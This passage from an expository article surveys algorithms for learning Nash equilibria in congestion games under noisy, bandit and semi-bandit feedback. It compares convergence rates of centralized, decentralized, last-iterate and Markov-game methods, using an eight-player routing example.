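Each term of the Nash regret is the most that any player could have saved, on average, by switching alone in that round. In the eight-player game, best responses from (8,0,0) pass through profiles with gaps of 6, 3 and 2 and then stop at an equilibrium, so their Nash regret is 11 however long the game continues. If Nash regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average gap goes to zero, and a round picked at random is probably close to an equilibrium, meaning that no player could save more than a small additive amount $\varepsilon$ by switching alone.

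Individual regret instead compares a player's cost with the cost of the best single strategy in hindsight, given what the others did. Low individual regret for every player leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by committing in advance to one strategy, but players may still use strategies that are always worse than another.

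### Why plain best response is unreliable

Suppose the eight players are at (4,2,2), and each observed cost has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. A player on link 1 pays 4 and would pay 6 on link 2. If the player compares one observation of each, link 2 looks cheaper about 8 percent of the time. Averaging five observations of each lowers this to about 0.1 percent. If the true difference were 0.1 instead of 2, reaching the same error rate would take about 1,900 observations of each, all taken while the loads stay the same. For a player on link 3, who would pay the same on link 1, link 1 will look cheaper in half of all comparisons.

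A switch that only looks like an improvement can raise the potential, so Rosenthal's argument no longer guarantees that play stops. If the players keep separate records, they also each have their own estimate of every cost, and best responses can cycle when costs differ between players, as in Milchtaich's example. Small errors can matter in games generally. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) gives two games with nearly equal payoffs in which better responses behave very differently.

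Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, add three objections to best-response dynamics that would apply even without noise. Players have to take turns, they have to know the loads of resources they aren't using, and best response gives an individual player no protection if the others behave differently.

### A central algorithm that pools the data

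The first algorithm of Cui and colleagues has a coordinator, such as a navigation app that sees every user's travel times. An app has a reason to recommend an equilibrium, since no driver then gains by ignoring its advice. Under semi-bandit feedback, each round goes as follows (the paper maximises rewards, so the signs here are reversed):

1. For every resource and load, average the costs seen so far and subtract a margin that shrinks with the number of observations $N_e(k)$. The number $\iota$ grows only logarithmically with $T$:

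$$\underline{f}_e(k) = \hat{f}_e(k) - \sqrt{\frac{\iota}{N_e(k)}}$$

2. Compute an equilibrium of the game with these optimistic costs.
3. Have everyone play it, and record the new costs.

The optimistic costs are again one number for each resource and load, so they define a congestion game with its own Rosenthal potential. In step 2, the algorithm simulates best responses in this game, always moving the player who can save most, and stops when nobody can save more than $1/T$. Each move lowers the potential by more than $1/T$ because the table of optimistic costs stays fixed. The potential can fall by at most about $nm$ in total, so the algorithm takes at most about $nmT$ steps.

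The margin gives resources with few observations low optimistic costs, so the players try them. It also limits each player's regret. With high probability, a resource's optimistic cost is at most its true cost and at least its true cost minus two margins. Suppose a player could lower their true cost by $g$ by switching strategies. The alternative's optimistic cost is at most its true cost, and at the computed equilibrium the present strategy's optimistic cost exceeds the alternative's by at most $1/T$. The present strategy's optimistic cost is therefore at least $g - 1/T$ below its true cost, so $g$ is at most two margins for each resource the player uses, plus $1/T$.

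What remains is to add up the margins over all rounds. The margins for one resource at one load add up to a multiple of $\sqrt{N_e(k)}$. There are $nm$ pairs of resource and load, and each round adds at most $m$ observations, so

$$\sum_{e,k} \sqrt{N_e(k)} \le \sqrt{nm \cdot mT} = m\sqrt{nT}$$

Cui and colleagues prove this bound on Nash regret, up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not include the number of strategies, because the unknowns are the entries of the cost table. One trip gives information about every route that shares a road with it.

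The average gap falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $nm^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For eight players on the ten-stage network, which has 20 edges, that is about $3{,}200/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. An earlier method that learns each profile separately needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of profiles, which is $2^{80}$ in this example.

Under bandit feedback, a player's total cost is a noisy sum of entries of the cost table, so the algorithm estimates the entries by regression. All players get the same margin in this version. Adding the same amount to every player's cost adds that amount to the potential, so step 2 still works. The Nash regret grows to about $n m^{3/2} \sqrt{T}$.

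### Learning without a coordinator

In the second algorithm of Cui and colleagues, each player uses only their own choices and costs. The algorithm relies on the expected potential $\Phi(\pi)$, the average of Rosenthal's potential when players randomise. The derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to the probability player $i$ assigns to a strategy is the expected cost of that strategy against the others. A player who estimates their own costs therefore learns which changes to their probabilities lower the potential.

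The players follow a method that Frank and Wolfe devised for minimising functions:

1. Everyone keeps their mixed strategy fixed for a block of rounds.
2. Each player estimates from their total costs what each resource costs them on average. This regression has at most $m$ unknowns, and it also predicts the costs of strategies the player never tried.
3. Each player shifts a small share of probability to the strategy with the lowest estimated cost, and a small share to a fixed distribution for exploring.

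In Step 3, each player shifts only a small share toward a best response. If all players switch fully at once, they can overshoot, as when two players sharing a link both move to the other link, again and again. With small shifts, each player's saving is proportional to the share shifted, while the interference between players is proportional to its square.

Cui and colleagues choose the exploring distribution by G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest variance of any prediction. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, this variance depends on the number of resources but not on the number of strategies, so the number of strategies does not appear in the bound.

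Without a coordinator, the Nash regret is at most about $n^2m^2T^{5/6}$ under bandit feedback and $n^2m^{3/2}T^{5/6}$ under semi-bandit feedback. The bound on the average gap therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times as many with a coordinator. In the eight-player game, scaled so that the highest cost is 1, reaching an average gap of one original unit of cost takes about 18,000 rounds with a coordinator and $2 \times 10^{22}$ without one, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both figures are upper bounds, and the second is too large to be a useful estimate of real learning times. Cui and colleagues ran no experiments.

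### Better rates, and protection for each player

Cui and colleagues left open whether players could reach an equilibrium with rules that also guarantee each player low regret. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues, 2023) gives such a rule for semi-bandit feedback. Each player keeps one probability per resource instead of one per strategy. The player can produce these $m$ probabilities by randomizing over at most $m+1$ strategies, and they are enough to determine expected costs.

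After each round, the player estimates the cost of each resource it used by dividing the observed cost by the probability of using that resource, and estimates zero for the others. If a player uses link 3 with probability 0.1 and it costs 5, the estimate is 50 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, which averages to the true cost of 5. But the standard deviation is 15, and it grows as the probability falls. Panageas and colleagues therefore keep every probability above a floor, which they lower over time. The player then shifts probability away from resources with high estimates. When all players do this at once, their updates add up to one noisy gradient step on the expected potential.

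If all players follow the rule and know $n$ and $m$, the average gap falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $n^{6.5}m^7/\varepsilon^5$ rounds. In the eight-player game that would be about $2 \times 10^{15}$ rounds, ignoring constants. A player's regret is at most about $m^2T^{4/5}$ whatever the others do. On acyclic networks, each update takes polynomial time, while the method of Cui and colleagues takes exponential time.

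Panageas and colleagues tested the rule with 2, 5 and 20 players on a chain of nodes with two parallel edges between consecutive nodes, which gives more than half a million routes. With two players, the gap of the average strategy fell roughly like $t^{-1/2}$, much faster than the proved rate of $t^{-1/5}$.

Dadi and colleagues extended the result to bandit feedback. Each player explores a small set of routes whose total costs determine the cost of every other route. On the ten-stage network, 11 routes are enough for all 1,024. They are a base route and ten variants, which change the first stage, the first two, the first three and so on. The cost of any route is then a sum in which each explored route counts at most once, with a plus or a minus sign. If each variant instead changed a single stage, finding the cost of the route that changes every stage would mean adding up the costs of the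 ten variants and subtracting the base route's cost nine times, which magnifies the error in the base route's cost ninefold. Dadi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a set that avoids this magnification on any acyclic network.

Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games*, kept the Frank–Wolfe approach but blended each new cost estimate with the old ones. The players can then update after every round instead of after a block. For the average gap, the methods compare as follows:

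| Method | What players see | Average gap shrinks like | Rounds to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, with coordinator | Total or separate costs, pooled | $T^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| Cui and colleagues, without | Own total or separate costs | $T^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Panageas and colleagues | Own separate costs | $T^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |
| Dadi and colleagues | Own total cost | $T^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |
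| Dong and colleagues | Own total cost | $T^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |

All these bounds are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, so they don't conflict with the hardness of mixed equilibria with exponentially small errors.

### Guarantees for the current round

A small average gap still allows bad rounds, possibly including the latest one. A last-iterate guarantee applies to the strategies in use at every round $t$, but it can be harder to get. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) studies two-player zero-sum games, a different class from congestion games. It reports that the best possible expected rate under bandit feedback is $t^{-1/3}$ for the latest round and $t^{-1/2}$ for averages. A 2025 method by Cai and colleagues converts average guarantees into last-iterate ones, but its assumptions can fail when congestion costs are nonlinear.

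*Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, November 2026) proves a last-iterate guarantee for symmetric games whose costs strictly increase with load. It targets the equilibrium in which all players choose among the resources with the same probabilities. In the eight-player game, each player picks link 1 with probability 0.6, link 2 with probability 0.229 and link 3 with probability 0.171. A player on link 1 then expects $7 \times 0.6 = 4.2$ others there and has an expected cost of 5.2, which is also the expected cost on the other two links.

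There is only one such equilibrium, because the expected potential is strongly convex when all players use the same probabilities. If everyone uses a resource with probability $y$, the expected potential divided by $n$ has a derivative in $y$ equal to the resource's expected cost, which is $1 + 7y$ for link 1. This cost rises with $y$ at a rate of at least $n - 1$ times the smallest increase in cost between neighbouring loads. The potential therefore has a single minimum, and the condition for that minimum is also the condition for an equilibrium.

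The convexity disappears when players use different probabilities. Take two players and two links with cost $f(k) = k$:

| Chance that player 1 uses link A | Chance that player 2 does | Expected potential | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The coin-tossing profile in the middle row has the lowest potential among profiles where all players use the same probabilities, but the potential falls if their probabilities move apart. Michou and colleagues therefore add a penalty of $\rho/2$ times the sum of squared differences between each player's probabilities and the group average (the table uses $\rho = 2$). If $\rho$ is large enough, the penalised potential is strongly convex and its only minimum is the symmetric equilibrium. For costs of the form $ak + b$, any $\rho$ greater than the largest $a$ is enough.

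Players can estimate the penalty without communicating if they see the load on each resource they use. For each resource, a player divides the number of other users, which is the load minus one, by their own probability of using it, and records zero when they don't use it. The expected value of this estimate is the sum of the other players' probabilities of using the resource. Each player then takes a gradient step and explores with a probability that shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$.

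If everyone follows this rule, the expected gap at round $t$ is at most a constant times $t^{-1/3}$ from any start, and the strategies converge to the equilibrium with probability one. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many rounds. The constant depends polynomially on $n$, $m$ and the size of the costs, but not on the number of strategies. Exploration alone prevents a faster rate with this schedule, because if one link always costs at least 2 more than another, players who still try it with probability proportional to $t^{-1/3}$ lose an amount proportional to $t^{-1/3}$.

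The guarantee comes with higher costs than at a pure equilibrium. In the eight-player game, the symmetric equilibrium has an expected total cost of 41.6, compared with 34 at the pure equilibrium (4,2,2) and 37 at the pure equilibrium (5,2,1). The players keep randomising, and their loads match one of these pure equilibria in only about one round in five. In the two-link game, each player's average cost is 1.5, compared with 1 at a pure equilibrium, and the penalty pushes the players away from the pure equilibrium.

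The rule also depends on every player following it. If an opponent in the two-link game always uses link A, the best reply is always link B. A player who follows the rule with $\rho = 2$ ends up on link A half the time, because the penalty favors imitation, and incurs an excess cost of 0.5 per round indefinitely. Michou and colleagues suggest that players track their regret and drop the penalty if it grows too large. Players also need to know $n$ and enough about the costs to choose $\rho$ and the step sizes.

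### Roads that change over time

In the models so far, each round's costs depend only on that round's loads. Cui and colleagues also introduced independent Markov congestion games, in which every resource has its own state. A resource's next state is random, with probabilities that depend on its current state and load. For example, a crowded road is more likely to have an accident, which raises its cost in the next round. The Nash regret of their centralized algorithm grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and with the sum of the numbers of states. For 20 roads with two states each, this sum is 40, while the number of combinations of states is over a million. But the algorithm needs a coordinator, restarts the game regularly, and has to compute an equilibrium of a large game each time.

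Dong and colleagues tested their method on a game of this general kind with eight players, four facilities and two states. In the "safe" state the players do best by crowding together, but if more than four of them choose the same facility, the game enters a "distancing" state with much higher costs, which ends only when they spread out evenly. On average over five runs, the players had learned after 150 updates to split evenly between the two best facilities in the safe state and across all four in the distancing state. The method converged much faster than projected gradient descent, but they kept the step size for projected gradient descent from an earlier paper, so tuning it might narrow the difference.

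*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, September 2026) removes the coordinator and the restarts. Each player sees the states, their own choices and their own total cost, and updates their strategy only for the current state. The potential is no longer exact, because a player's choice changes the future states of the roads, which affects the potential through everyone's costs, while the player counts only their own. Etesami works with games in which, when one player changes strategy, the change in the potential and the change in that player's cost differ by at most $\alpha$. He shows that Markov congestion games have a small $\alpha$ if a single player has little influence on the states.

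The average gap then shrinks like $T^{-2/15}$ toward a floor that goes to zero as this influence does. Halving the part above the floor takes about 180 times as many rounds. If the players may hold their strategies fixed while they collect samples, Etesami's general bound improves to $T^{-1/4}$, again with a floor. The proofs assume that players who keep exploring visit every state regularly, from any starting point. As an application, Etesami considers job owners who choose among machines whose speed varies at random. They can learn approximately stable choices from their own delays, without a central scheduler.
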